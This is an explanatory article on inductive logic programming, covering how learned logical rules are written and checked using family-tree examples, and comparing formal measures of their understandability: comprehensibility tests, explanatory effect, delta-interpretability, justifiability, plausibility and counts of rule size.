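# Formal criteria for understandable learned rules: conciseness and other measures in inductive logic programming

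## Learned logical rules and how to read them

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that finds a set of logical rules which, together with given background knowledge, explains a set of examples. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. An ILP system usually produces a handful of if-then statements that a person can read and argue with, whereas a trained neural network is a large array of numerical weights. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the results of machine learning intelligible to people, value ILP mainly for this readability. Scientists wanted it earlier, too. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) quotes a 1994 paper by Srinivasan and colleagues, for whom "a theory must be understandable and open to critical analysis".

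People can read a rule without understanding it, and understanding is hard to measure. ILP systems therefore mostly minimise something a program can count, such as the number of conditions in the rules. Experiments with people are needed to test whether rules with lower counts are easier to understand. In *Turning 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) cite one experiment in which learned rules improved people's understanding, and add that more work is needed to establish when this happens.

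### A family tree in clauses

The nine facts below come from a worked example by Cropper and Dumančić. They are all the information the system has about one family, and the task is to learn what a grandparent is.

```
mother(ann,amy).      father(steve,amy).
mother(ann,andy).     father(steve,andy).
mother(amy,bob).      father(andy,spongebob).
mother(amy,amelia).   father(gavin,amelia).
mother(linda,gavin).
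```

Here mother and father are predicates, which are named properties or relations. The first fact means "Ann is the mother of Amy". A predicate applied to its arguments, with or without a "not" in front, is a literal. Lower-case arguments stand for particular individuals, and capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. ILP systems usually treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it, so Bob, who has no father on record, counts as having none.

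A clause is one if-then rule:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the clause means that A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of some C and C is the mother of B. The conclusion on the left is the head of the clause, and the conditions on the right are its body. The choice of letters is arbitrary, but a letter repeated within a clause refers to the same person each time, so both conditions here concern the same C. If only the second C were changed to D, the body would require only that A is somebody's mother and B has a mother.

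A rule set is all the clauses that a learner outputs. When several clauses have the same head, the conclusion holds if any one of their bodies does. The order of the clauses does not affect their logical meaning, but it can change what happens when they run in Prolog, the programming language that many of these systems use to execute their rules.

### The learning task, checked by hand

An ILP task consists of background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The system looks for a rule set H such that

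- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The sign ⊨ stands for "entails", which means that if everything on the left is true, the example on the right must be true. A rule set that meets the first condition is complete, and one that meets the second is consistent. The family example has four positive examples and one negative.

```
Positive:  grandparent(ann,amelia).      grandparent(steve,amelia).
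           grandparent(steve,spongebob). grandparent(linda,amelia).
Negative:  grandparent(amy,amelia).
```

With ann for A and amelia for B, the candidate clause with two mother conditions requires a C who is a child of Ann and the mother of Amelia. Ann's recorded children are Amy and Andy, and Amy is Amelia's mother, so the clause entails this example. Steve is nobody's mother, so both of his examples fail the first condition. Linda is Gavin's mother, but Gavin is Amelia's father, so her example fails the second condition. The clause correctly does not entail the negative example, because neither of Amy's children, Amelia and Bob, is anyone's mother. The clause is therefore consistent, but it is incomplete because it entails only one of the four positive examples.

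Each of the three missing examples runs through a different combination of mothers and fathers, so each needs its own clause. The head stays the same, and only the two predicates in the body change:

| Example covered | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Amelia | mother(A,C) | mother(C,B) |
| Steve and Amelia | father(A,C) | mother(C,B) |
| Steve and Spongebob | father(A,C) | father(C,B) |
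| Linda and Amelia | mother(A,C) | father(C,B) |

These four clauses form a complete and consistent rule set. They also entail three correct pairs that were not among the examples (Ann and Bob, Steve and Bob, Ann and Spongebob). The purpose of learning a rule is to go beyond the data in this way. *ANDRE* (2026), a recent system that combines logic with neural-network methods, learns the same four clauses from a similar family.

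The background knowledge decides how the answer can look. Suppose it also contained a parent predicate, true of mothers and fathers alike. Then a single clause would do:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

Some systems can define such a helper predicate for themselves.

### Many rule sets fit the same examples

The four clauses are one of many solutions. A learner could return the four positive examples as facts. That rule set is also complete and consistent, but it does not generalize beyond the examples, so it answers no when queried about Ann and Bob. Wahlig (2022), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, describes this as the worst case for an ILP problem, with one clause for each positive example, which amounts to storing the training data.

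Something odder also fits:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- not mother(C,A).
```

The clause means "A is a grandparent of B if no mother of A is on record". Ann, Steve and Linda have no recorded mother, while Amy does, so the clause classifies all five examples correctly. But it also makes Ann a grandparent of her own daughter and of herself. Adding grandparent(ann,amy) as a negative example would eliminate it. A wrong clause is much less likely to fit by accident in a grandparent task from *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), because every pair among its nine people that is not a positive example counts as negative, giving 7 positive and 74 negative examples. The list of memorised facts would still fit all of them.

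Other competing rules are correct but contain redundant conditions. Cropper and Cerna (2025), in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, use a predicate f that is true of 5 and 7 and false of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The rule "A is odd, greater than 3 and less than 8" fits these examples. Adding the condition that A is an integer changes nothing, because every odd number is an integer.

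Mislabelled data also complicate learning. In Michalski's train problem, an old test case for ILP, the learner has to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by their cars. In Wahlig's version with four trains, the two truly eastbound trains each have a two-wheeled car, and a third train is mislabelled as eastbound. One clause about two-wheeled cars describes the real pattern. To fit the data perfectly, the learner must add a second clause, about short three-wheeled cars, just to reproduce the error. Most systems therefore relax the task and look for a rule set that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

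So the examples alone do not determine which rule set a learner should return. Most systems choose the smallest one that fits, though they measure size in different ways. In the family example, size alone would select the wrong rule set, because the four correct clauses contain twelve literals, while the memorised facts contain four and the absurd clause about missing mothers contains two. To make the preference for small rule sets work, a learner needs more examples and a language bias, which is a set of restrictions, fixed before learning starts, on what a clause may contain. A ban on the names of individuals rules out the memorised list, and a ban on negation rules out the absurd clause.

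Even then, several rule sets can be equally good. Popper, an ILP system that Cropper and Morel published in 2021, searches for an optimal rule set, but *CRAFT* (2026), a study of software for robot agents, found that its choice among tied rule sets depended on a random seed in Python. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different explanations.

### Recursion

A grandparent is exactly two steps up the tree. An ancestor can be any number of steps up, and clauses of the grandparent kind cannot define the word, because each distance would need a clause of its own. Recursion gets round this by letting the predicate in the head of a clause appear again in the body:

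```
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), ancestor(C,B).
```

A parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. *Efficient predicate invention using shared "NeMuS"* (2019) derives these two clauses from a family in which Jake is the father of Alice, Alice the mother of Ted, and Ted the father of Bob. The first clause does not show that Jake is an ancestor of Bob, because Jake is not Bob's parent. But Jake is Alice's parent, so by the second clause he is Bob's ancestor if Alice is. Alice is not Bob's parent either, but she is Ted's, so by the same clause she is Bob's ancestor if Ted is. Ted is Bob's parent, so the first clause makes him Bob's ancestor, and Alice and Jake are therefore Bob's ancestors too.

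Cropper and Dumančić make the same comparison for paths through a network. Without recursion, four clauses cover paths of up to four links but no longer ones, and most learners would need an example of each length to find them. Two recursive clauses cover every length. But recursive rule sets are harder to learn. The second ancestor clause is useless without the first, because the chain of questions would never reach an answer, and Popper discards candidates that lack such a starting case. Older systems built rule sets one clause at a time, each from one example. According to Cropper and colleagues, these systems needed an example of the starting case and then one of the recursive case, in that order.

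### Flat rules, rule lists and trees

Much of the research on readable rules concerns flat rules, which are simpler. Suppose a table has one row per person, with columns (attributes) for job, whether the person enjoys Lego, and whether the person is happy. A flat rule over these attributes would be "if the job is Lego builder and the person enjoys Lego, then the person is happy". Written as a clause, this is happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A). The clause has one variable, and every condition concerns the same row.

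Relational rules can refer to individuals that the head does not mention, like the C in the grandparent clause. In the original train problem, one solution is that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is short, has two wheels and has a closed roof. A table with the columns "has a short car" and "has a closed car" does not record whether the same car is both short and closed. Adding a column for each combination would fix this, but the number of columns can grow quickly. Cropper and Dumančić calculate that a table needs n³ columns to represent addition over n numbers.

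Rule lists differ from rule sets in how one reads them. In a rule set each clause stands by itself. In a rule list the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies, as in this example about repairing machines:

1. If some part is worn and irreplaceable, send the machine back.
2. Otherwise, if some part is worn, fix the machine.
3. Otherwise, the machine is fine.

Read on its own, the second rule is wrong. A machine with a worn engine and a worn chain satisfies "some part is worn", yet it should go back to the manufacturer because engines are irreplaceable. The word "otherwise" implies a further condition, which a count of only the written conditions would miss.

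A decision tree presents the same content in the form of branching questions (is any part worn? if so, is it irreplaceable?), and each path from the first question to an answer corresponds to one rule. TILDE, an ILP system from 1998, learns trees with relational questions like these. The list above is one of its trees written as ordered rules.

### Current systems and uses

Cropper and Dumančić compare seventeen systems and warn that their entries are coarse. Six of the systems show the range. In the table, "optimal" means that the system is designed to return the best rule set by its own measure, often size.

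| System | Year | Output | Recursion | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 1998 | Logical trees | No | No |
| Aleph | 2001 | Clauses, negation allowed | Partly | No |
| ILASP | 2014 | Answer set programs | Yes | Yes |
| Metagol | 2015 | Clauses without negation | Yes | Yes |
| FastLAS | 2020 | Answer set programs | No | Yes |
| Popper | 2021 | Clauses without negation | Yes | Yes |

Answer set programs are rule sets in a richer language, which also allows choices and hard constraints.

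Popper repeatedly generates a candidate rule set, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out other candidates without testing them. In the number example, "A is even" covers neither 5 nor 7, so no rule that adds conditions to it can cover them either. "A is odd" wrongly covers 3 and 9, and so will any more general rule. Cropper and Cerna's system Reducer adds a check for pointless conditions, such as the one about integers, and cuts learning times by up to 99 per cent without loss of accuracy.

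Much of the applied work of 2026 uses Popper. *World2Rules* (2026) uses it to learn safety rules for aviation, and *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses it to learn a robot's task rules from demonstrations of jobs such as sorting and block assembly. *HyDI* (2026) sorts chemicals into the classes of the ChEBI database, using either a Popper rule or a deep-learning model for each class, whichever performs better. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to learn a table of how relations combine, then checks a language model's reasoning steps against that table.

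*Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) uses a relative of FastLAS to learn rules that detect failures in the oxidation of ethylene. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies ILP to legal decisions. In the robot study *CRAFT*, a competing method scored 0.075 higher than Popper in situations new to the robot, although the comparison used only one configuration of Popper and a restricted set of predicates.

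## Deciding what an understandable rule must let a person do

The clause "A is a grandparent of B if no mother of A is on record" has two literals, and anyone can apply it in seconds. But it will mislead someone who reads it to learn what a grandparent is. Whether the clause counts as understandable therefore depends on whether the reader needs to apply it or to learn the concept from it. Machine-learning researchers asked for understandable output for more than thirty years before anyone in ILP defined understandability in a way that an experiment could test.

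### From a postulate to a habit

Ryszard Michalski, who also set the train problem, made understandability a requirement for machine learning in 1983. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) paraphrases his comprehensibility postulate as asking for output that resembles in structure and meaning what a human expert would produce, and that comes in "chunks" a person can understand. In psychology, a chunk is whatever a person holds in memory as a single item, and George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory has room for about seven. Michalski called the postulate "crucial", but it included no procedure for checking whether a rule set met it. An ILP program for chess endgames later turned the idea of chunks into a numerical limit, capping each predicate's definition at between five and nine clauses.

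Chess had also shown that readable form is not enough. In the early 1980s researchers trained decision trees to classify endgame positions. A decision tree is as symbolic as a rule set, yet chess experts had difficulty understanding these trees because they were so complex. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote about that problem in 1983, and in 1988 proposed three criteria for machine learning, each of which includes the one before:

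- A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data.
- It meets the strong criterion if it also states its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the data alone.

Later writers have interpreted the strong criterion in different ways. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, takes it to require hypotheses and explanations, and judges that most modern machine learning, including the Go program AlphaGo, has met only the weak criterion. On that reading, a language model that explains its answers in fluent English might meet the strong one. The model fails if the criterion requires the hypothesis itself in symbolic form, because its English explanations do not produce its answers. *Refinement Type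 Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive-Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs* (2021) instead equates the strong criterion with programs whose meaning both machines and people can understand, and assumes that programs written in a programming language qualify.

Industry wanted the same thing. In *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, a lecture announcement, Kodratoff (1994) reported that industrial applications of machine learning had almost nothing in common. Some needed very simple algorithms and others the most complex ones, and some had plenty of noise in the data while others tolerated none. But users everywhere demanded results they could comprehend, and their enthusiasm grew with the comprehensibility of the results. Kodratoff asked researchers to stop giving "absolute supremacy" to accuracy and to the complexity of algorithms, but admitted that "we do not understand comprehensibility!"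 In another text that year, he called for a hunt for "probably approximate comprehensible learning", a play on probably approximately correct learning, the mathematical theory of when a learner can generalise.

The search made little progress, and researchers mostly fell back on one of two substitutes. The first was symbolic form. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) argues that ILP's hypotheses provide "transparency and comprehensibility" because they are symbolic and people can inspect them. Wahlig also credits logic programs with a high level of comprehensibility, citing Michie's strong criterion. But being able to inspect a rule does not guarantee understanding it, since the chess experts could also inspect the endgame trees and still did not understand them.

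The other substitute was small size. Ai and colleagues observe that researchers have usually tied comprehensibility to model complexity. Preferring small models also helps against overfitting (the argument known as Occam's razor), so designers had a second reason to build in that preference and little reason to question whether smaller models are easier to understand.

Michael Pazzani did question it in 2000, objecting that no study had shown that "people find smaller models more comprehensible", or that size was the only thing that mattered. Even if people do better with short rules on the whole, they could still be baffled by a short rule whose conditions make no sense to them. A year later, Pazzani and colleagues reported that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected monotonicity, meaning that a change in one direction, such as a worsening symptom, always counts towards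 the same conclusion.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, quote Pazzani's objection and agree with it. The criticism came from inside the field, since Fürnkranz had written with co-authors in 2012 that rules offer the best trade-off between human and machine understandability. Their extreme example is a default model that always predicts the most common class. It has no conditions, so no rule set can be smaller, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

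### Comprehensibility as a reading test

Ute Schmid, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published a measurable definition of comprehensibility in 2017 and extended the work in 2018. They based it on school reading comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it, some of which require inference. They replaced the passage with a rule set P and the child with a population of people S. The comprehensibility C(S,P) is the average accuracy of people from S who study P briefly and then, when they can no longer see it, use it to classify new cases drawn at random.

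Suppose five people study the grandparent clause with two parent conditions, put it away, and then each judge ten pairs from a family they have not seen. If they get 10, 9, 9, 7 and 5 right, C is 40/50, or 0.8. If half the pairs are a grandparent and grandchild, guessing gives about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 would mean the clause had not helped them.

C(S,P) depends on the population S, so a rule has no single score. A rule about ring structures in molecules may score 0.95 with chemists and 0.5 with everyone else. C also mixes memory with understanding, because people can no longer see the rule when they apply it. They may do badly on a long rule set because they have forgotten the third clause, even though they understood it when they read it. C may therefore be too low for someone who keeps the rules on the screen while working.

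"Briefly" is vague, so the 2018 paper adds inspection time, T(S,P), the average time people spend studying P before they apply it. Two rule sets with the same accuracy can differ a good deal in how long they take to read.

Two further measures concern names. A predicate is public if it belongs to the background knowledge of everyone in the population, and private otherwise. In this version of the grandparent clause, parent is public and p is private:

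```
p(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is the average proportion of times that people give a private predicate its correct public name. If 18 out of 20 readers write "grandparent" for p, R is 0.9. Naming time, N(S,p), is the average time they study the rules before offering a name. Both measures are useful when a learner defines its own helper predicates, because it has no meaningful names for them.

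Fürnkranz and colleagues use the accuracy measure to compare models. They define one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a user makes fewer mistakes in applying it to new cases. A mistake here means departing from the model, so a person who correctly applies a false rule makes none. A reviewer noted that the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had described the comprehension of language in much the same way in 1981, as the ability to draw valid conclusions from a sentence.

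### What a person gains from an explanation

A high C does not show that a rule taught anybody anything. Readers may have known it already, or they could have worked it out from the examples. Michie's ultra-strong criterion therefore requires a comparison, and Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, wrote it as a subtraction. For a given predicate, group of people and set of examples,

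E_ex = C_ex − C

Here C is the group's mean accuracy on new cases after studying the examples on their own, and C_ex is its mean accuracy after briefly studying an explanation based on the rule set that the machine learned from those examples. The explanatory effect, E_ex, is the second accuracy minus the first. The learned rule set is beneficial to the group if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative; otherwise it has no observable effect. For example, if people classify 60 per cent of new cases correctly after studying the examples, the effect is +0.2 if they classify 80 per cent correctly after the explanation and −0.1 if they classify 50 per cent correctly.

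The effect cannot exceed the room for improvement, which is 1 − C. Many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so in their 2021 study Ai and colleagues disguised it as an unfamiliar game about islands and their resources.

The formula also scores the whole explanation, including its wording and layout. Participants in the island game read text and saw pictures generated from the learned rules, so they did not have to work through the clauses themselves. A disappointing effect could come from a clumsy sentence as easily as from the rule.

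*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer version of the definition. It randomly assigns each person to study either examples or explanations, so that nobody benefits from having already studied the other. It also allows scores other than accuracy. In one task, people looking for a fault in an electrical circuit choose which point to test first, and the score runs from 0 for a test that yields no information to 1 for the best test available. To be called an ultra-strong learner, a machine must have a positive effect, backed by suitable statistics.

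The 2025 version places no limit on the form of the machine's output, whereas the 2021 paper considered only symbolic learners. A system might therefore satisfy this condition for ultra-strong learning while failing the strong criterion, which Michie ranked below it. For example, a neural network with a good tutoring program might show a positive explanatory effect without stating its hypothesis in symbols.

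Human trials are slow, and Ai and colleagues also tried a faster measure, in which language models graded explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, depth and level of detail. The models gave higher grades to explanations written by language models than to the hand-made templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. But people who read the machine-written explanations did no better than people who learned from examples alone. A high grade from a language model is therefore poor evidence of a positive explanatory effect.

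Researchers at IBM proposed a related measure that need not involve people at all. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, define interpretability relative to a target model, which can be a person or something simple such as a linear formula or a small decision tree. A procedure passes information to the target model M_T and so turns it into an updated model M_T′. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

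e(M_T′) ≤ δ · e(M_T)

where e is the expected error on the cases of interest. The updated model has to stay in the same class as the original. A linear formula may change its weights, for example, but it may not become a neural network. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the arrangement to a parent who judges a teacher by testing the child before and after the lesson. A δ near 0 means that errors have almost vanished. If the child does worse afterwards, δ is above 1, and the teacher was "interpretable but bad".

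Because the definition is an inequality, a procedure that satisfies it for δ = 0.5 also satisfies it for 0.8. The informative figure is the smallest δ that works, which is the error afterwards divided by the error before. If "before" means after studying the examples alone, and performance means accuracy, the two measures are linked:

δ = (1 − C_ex) / (1 − C) = 1 − E_ex / (1 − C)

So δ is below 1 exactly when the explanatory effect is positive. The two measures can still rank explanations differently. An explanation that cuts errors from 40 to 20 per cent and one that cuts them from 4 to 2 per cent both have δ = 0.5, but their explanatory effects are 0.20 and 0.02. The ratio is fairer to readers who already made few errors, but it cannot be computed for readers who made none to begin with.

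An earlier version of the definition, in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), called the complex model itself interpretable if there was some procedure through which it could help the target. The later version applies the term to the procedure. For logical rules, the earlier version leads to the claim that a rule set is understandable, and the later one to the claim that one way of presenting it helped one kind of reader. An experiment can refute the second claim but hardly the first, since someone might always find a better presentation.

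The measure of error is also open. In one of the IBM examples, a semiconductor engineer used a list of rules to improve a manufacturing process, and the measure was wafer yield. In another, about book reviews, people expected certain words to signal praise or blame, and the measure was how many of those words the informed model picked out. A value of δ therefore means little unless the reader knows the measure, since it could reflect improvement in a process or agreement with what people already believe.

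The reader of a rule can be a language model instead of a person. *It's 2025* (2025) introduces Narrative Learning, a method whose learned model is a passage of plain text. Language models, called underlings, apply the text to each case. In early experiments, open-source models behind the frontier occasionally misread the text. Frontier models stopped doing so, although some of the texts were still incomplete or impossible to apply. Counting such failures is a simple way to check for instructions that no reader could follow. It is a weaker guide to how hard a text is for people, because a frontier model may easily apply a text that people cannot.

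### Agreement with knowledge, and acceptance

A person can apply a rule without error and still find that it contradicts what they already know. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore divide interpretability into syntactic, epistemic and pragmatic aspects. Comprehensibility covers the syntactic aspect. The epistemic aspect is whether the model agrees with existing knowledge, and the pragmatic aspect is whether it serves its purpose.

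For the epistemic side they use justifiability, which David Martens and Bart Baesens introduced in 2010. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes. A justifiable model must obey the hard constraints, while the soft ones are preferences. A lender might insist that a higher income never counts against an applicant, which is a monotonicity constraint on one variable. Other constraints involve several variables, such as a preference for one group of variables over another.

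Once someone has written down the constraints, a program can count the violations without a human trial. But the count depends on how that person divides up their knowledge. "The date has no influence on the weather" could be one constraint or 365. Martens and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 by using a weighted sum over the variables. The sum is based on the fraction of cases in which the model must use each variable to tell the classes apart, but someone still has to choose the weights.

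Plausibility is the likelihood that a user accepts the model, where "accepted" means "generally agreed to be satisfactory or right". Fürnkranz and colleagues call this notion inherently subjective, and measuring it means asking people. In their example, one learned rule predicts that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the summer Olympics. Another predicts it if at least one record was made there and the city has at least 22 companies or organisations. Anyone can apply either rule, and neither contradicts common knowledge, but users rated the first highly and the second poorly.

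In the paper's ordering, people must comprehend a rule before they can check it against what they know, and they will not find it plausible if it conflicts with that knowledge. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is too strong as a general law, because people sometimes accept a claim that contradicts their beliefs if the evidence is good enough. The boundaries between the notions are also not sharp, since the paper classes plausibility as pragmatic in one passage and as epistemic in another.

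### The odd-day rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model according to which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. It fits in one clause, if every day that the clause does not cover counts as a day of falling temperature:

```
rises(A) :- odd(A).
```

A learner could easily return this clause. Given four days, with rises on the 3rd and 7th and falls on the 4th and 10th, it is complete and consistent, and it has only two literals. The table lists the predicted result under each definition. The figures are invented, because no trial has been run.

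| Measure | Expected value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Close to 1 | Adults can tell odd from even |
| Inspection time | A few seconds | There is one condition to read |
| Predicate recognition | Close to 0 | The condition has nothing to do with temperature |
| Explanatory effect | −0.10 | Accuracy drops from 60 to 50 per cent |
| Smallest δ | 1.25 | Errors rise from 40 to 50 per cent |
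| Justifiability | Low | The date should not affect the weather |
| Plausibility | Low | Few people would believe it |

Predicate recognition is the surprising entry. If we hide the name in the head, the clause becomes p(A) :- odd(A). Readers asked what p means will quickly and confidently answer "odd", and none will answer "the temperature rises". The naming test thus exposes a fault that the classification test misses, which supports the remark by Fürnkranz and colleagues that the 2018 experiments partly capture epistemic aspects too.

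The explanatory effect in the table depends on two assumptions. The first is that people who study records of past days, including air pressure and wind, learn enough to get 60 per cent of new days right. If they learn nothing and guess, they score 50 per cent, and the odd-day rule has no effect. The second is that readers follow the rule. Readers who find it ridiculous will ignore it and rely on their own judgement, so a false rule that sounded sensible would do more damage.

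The same paper's second weather model predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be roughly the same as today's. It does well on comprehensibility because people can apply it, and on justifiability because it agrees with their experience. Nobody finds it a satisfying explanation of the weather, but it may well have a positive explanatory effect on people who have to forecast tomorrow's temperature, because it is often nearly right.

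### Matching the definition to the purpose

An auditor has to predict what a rule set will do and find the clauses that should not be there. Comprehensibility suits the first task, preferably measured with the rules in view, and inspection time matters if there are hundreds of clauses to read. Justifiability suits the second, since each violated constraint identifies a clause to check. The explanatory effect would mislead here because it scores people's answers against the truth, while the auditor needs to predict the rule set's answer even when that answer is wrong. The fault in the odd-day rule is easy to find because the rule is highly comprehensible.

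The strong criterion is also easiest to defend for auditing. If the symbolic rules make the decisions, the auditor can read exactly what the system runs. A fluent explanation of an opaque model may help readers and still be false about the model. Checking that the output is symbolic also requires no human participants. However, this check establishes only that there are rules to read, as there were for the chess experts, and not that anyone can understand them.

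In teaching, the relevant measure is the explanatory effect, with separate groups and new cases in the final test. Comprehensibility alone is not enough because it can include what students already knew. When students start from very different levels, δ is also useful. The order of lessons can matter as much as the rule. Ai and colleagues found tasks that people understood better if they learned one before the other, and so extended the explanatory effect to whole curricula.

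Justifiability is hard to apply to discoveries, because a finding that violates no one's expectations is hardly a discovery. A rule that violates a constraint should therefore be investigated rather than rejected. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to detect malicious software. People later found that it relied mainly on how grammatical the comments in the code were. That rule is short and seems obvious in hindsight, since malware writers have little reason to make their code readable. In another of their cases, on the pleasantness of smells, the five most important features in a simple model gave experts ideas for further laboratory experiments. The work a result lets experts do next is a better test of its scientific value than whether they believed it on first reading.

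DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) lists producing interpretable conclusions, as DENDRAL did, among the themes still central to AI for science. King's robot scientist Adam, which studied yeast genes, represented competing hypotheses in logic and chose experiments to distinguish between them. King grants that deep networks often predict accurately without such explicit theories, but argues that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy, because people still choose the problem, the data and the measure of success.

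Plausibility is the right measure when a rule is useful only if someone agrees to act on it. It varies with the question as well as the person. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a doctor who asks why a patient caught a disease may want to hear about medical conditions, while the patient may want to hear about habits. For their own experiments, they chose topics on which participants could follow the rules but could not reliably judge whether they were valid, and so had to rely on common sense. People in that position can find a false rule entirely convincing, and the rule then counts as fully plausible under the definition.

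## Counting the size of a rule set

ILP researchers usually use small size as a proxy for understandability, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explainable AI, lists brevity among the most common proxies in the wider field. But researchers count different things, so which of two rule sets is smaller can depend on the measure used.

### What to count

Textual size is a count of the clauses, literals or symbols in a rule set. The main versions are these:

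- **Clauses.** The number of if-then rules.
- **Literals.** The number of literals in all clauses together, heads included. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) defines size this way, and *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes a cost function that adds the same count to the number of errors. Other work on rule learning, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues, often counts only the conditions, which is the number of literals minus the number of clauses.
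- **Longest clause.** The number of literals in the longest single clause.
- **Distinct variables.** The number of different variables in a clause, which is how many individuals the reader has to keep apart. For a whole rule set, one takes the clause with the most.
- **Sz(P).** The number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in the rule set P. (A function symbol builds one term out of others, such as s(A) for "the number after A".)

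*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2017) introduced the last measure, as well as the reading test for comprehensibility. The clause grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B) has three occurrences of predicate symbols and six of variables, so Sz is 9. It has three literals and three distinct variables.

### Four family programs

Schmid and colleagues needed rule sets of different sizes on a subject everyone knows. They wrote programs for four family relations, each in two versions. The first version uses only father and mother:

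```
% grandfather
grandfather(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).
grandfather(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).

% grandparent
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).   % father's father
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).   % mother's father
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).   % mother's mother
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).   % father's mother

% great-grandparent
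greatgrandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,D), father(D,B).
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,D), mother(D,B).
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,D), father(D,B).
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,D), mother(D,B).
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,D), father(D,B).
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,D), mother(D,B).
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,D), mother(D,B).
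greatgrandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,D), father(D,B).

% ancestor
ancestor(A,B) :- father(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- father(A,C), ancestor(C,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- mother(A,C), ancestor(C,B).
```

The second version adds a helper predicate for "parent". Its two clauses belong to each of the four programs and count towards the size of each:

```
% part of every program below
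parent(A,B) :- father(A,B).
parent(A,B) :- mother(A,B).

% grandfather
grandfather(A,B) :- father(A,C), parent(C,B).

% grandparent
grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).

% great-grandparent
greatgrandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,D), parent(D,B).

% ancestor
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), ancestor(C,B).
```

The original always names the target predicate p and the helper p1, so that readers have to work out the meaning for themselves. Sz is the same with either set of names because it depends on the number of symbols, not their meaning. The original's shorter grandfather clause also has its two conditions in the wrong order, with the helper first and father second, so it defines a parent of somebody's father. In the accompanying family tree, Matilda is the mother of John and John is the father of Harry, so this clause would make Matilda Harry's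 grandfather. The clause above corrects the order and has the same size.

| Program | Clauses | Literals | Longest clause | Distinct variables | Sz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Grandfather, with parent | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Grandparent, with parent | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 96 |
| Great-grandparent, with parent | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
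| Ancestor | 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Ancestor, with parent | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

Every predicate here has two arguments and every argument is a variable, so each literal adds 3 to Sz. Defining parent takes four literals, which add 12. That is more than the definition saves in the grandfather program, where only one of the two steps can be through either parent. For relatives n generations apart, the program without parent has 2ⁿ clauses of n + 1 literals each, so its Sz is 3(n + 1)2ⁿ. With parent, Sz is 3(n + 1) + 12. At four generations, Sz is 240 without parent and 27 with it.

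The helper also changes how the four concepts rank by size. Ancestor is the second smallest program without the helper and the largest with it. Schmid and colleagues describe ancestor as textually small but mentally demanding because it is recursive. Their description better fits the version without the helper.

### When the counts disagree

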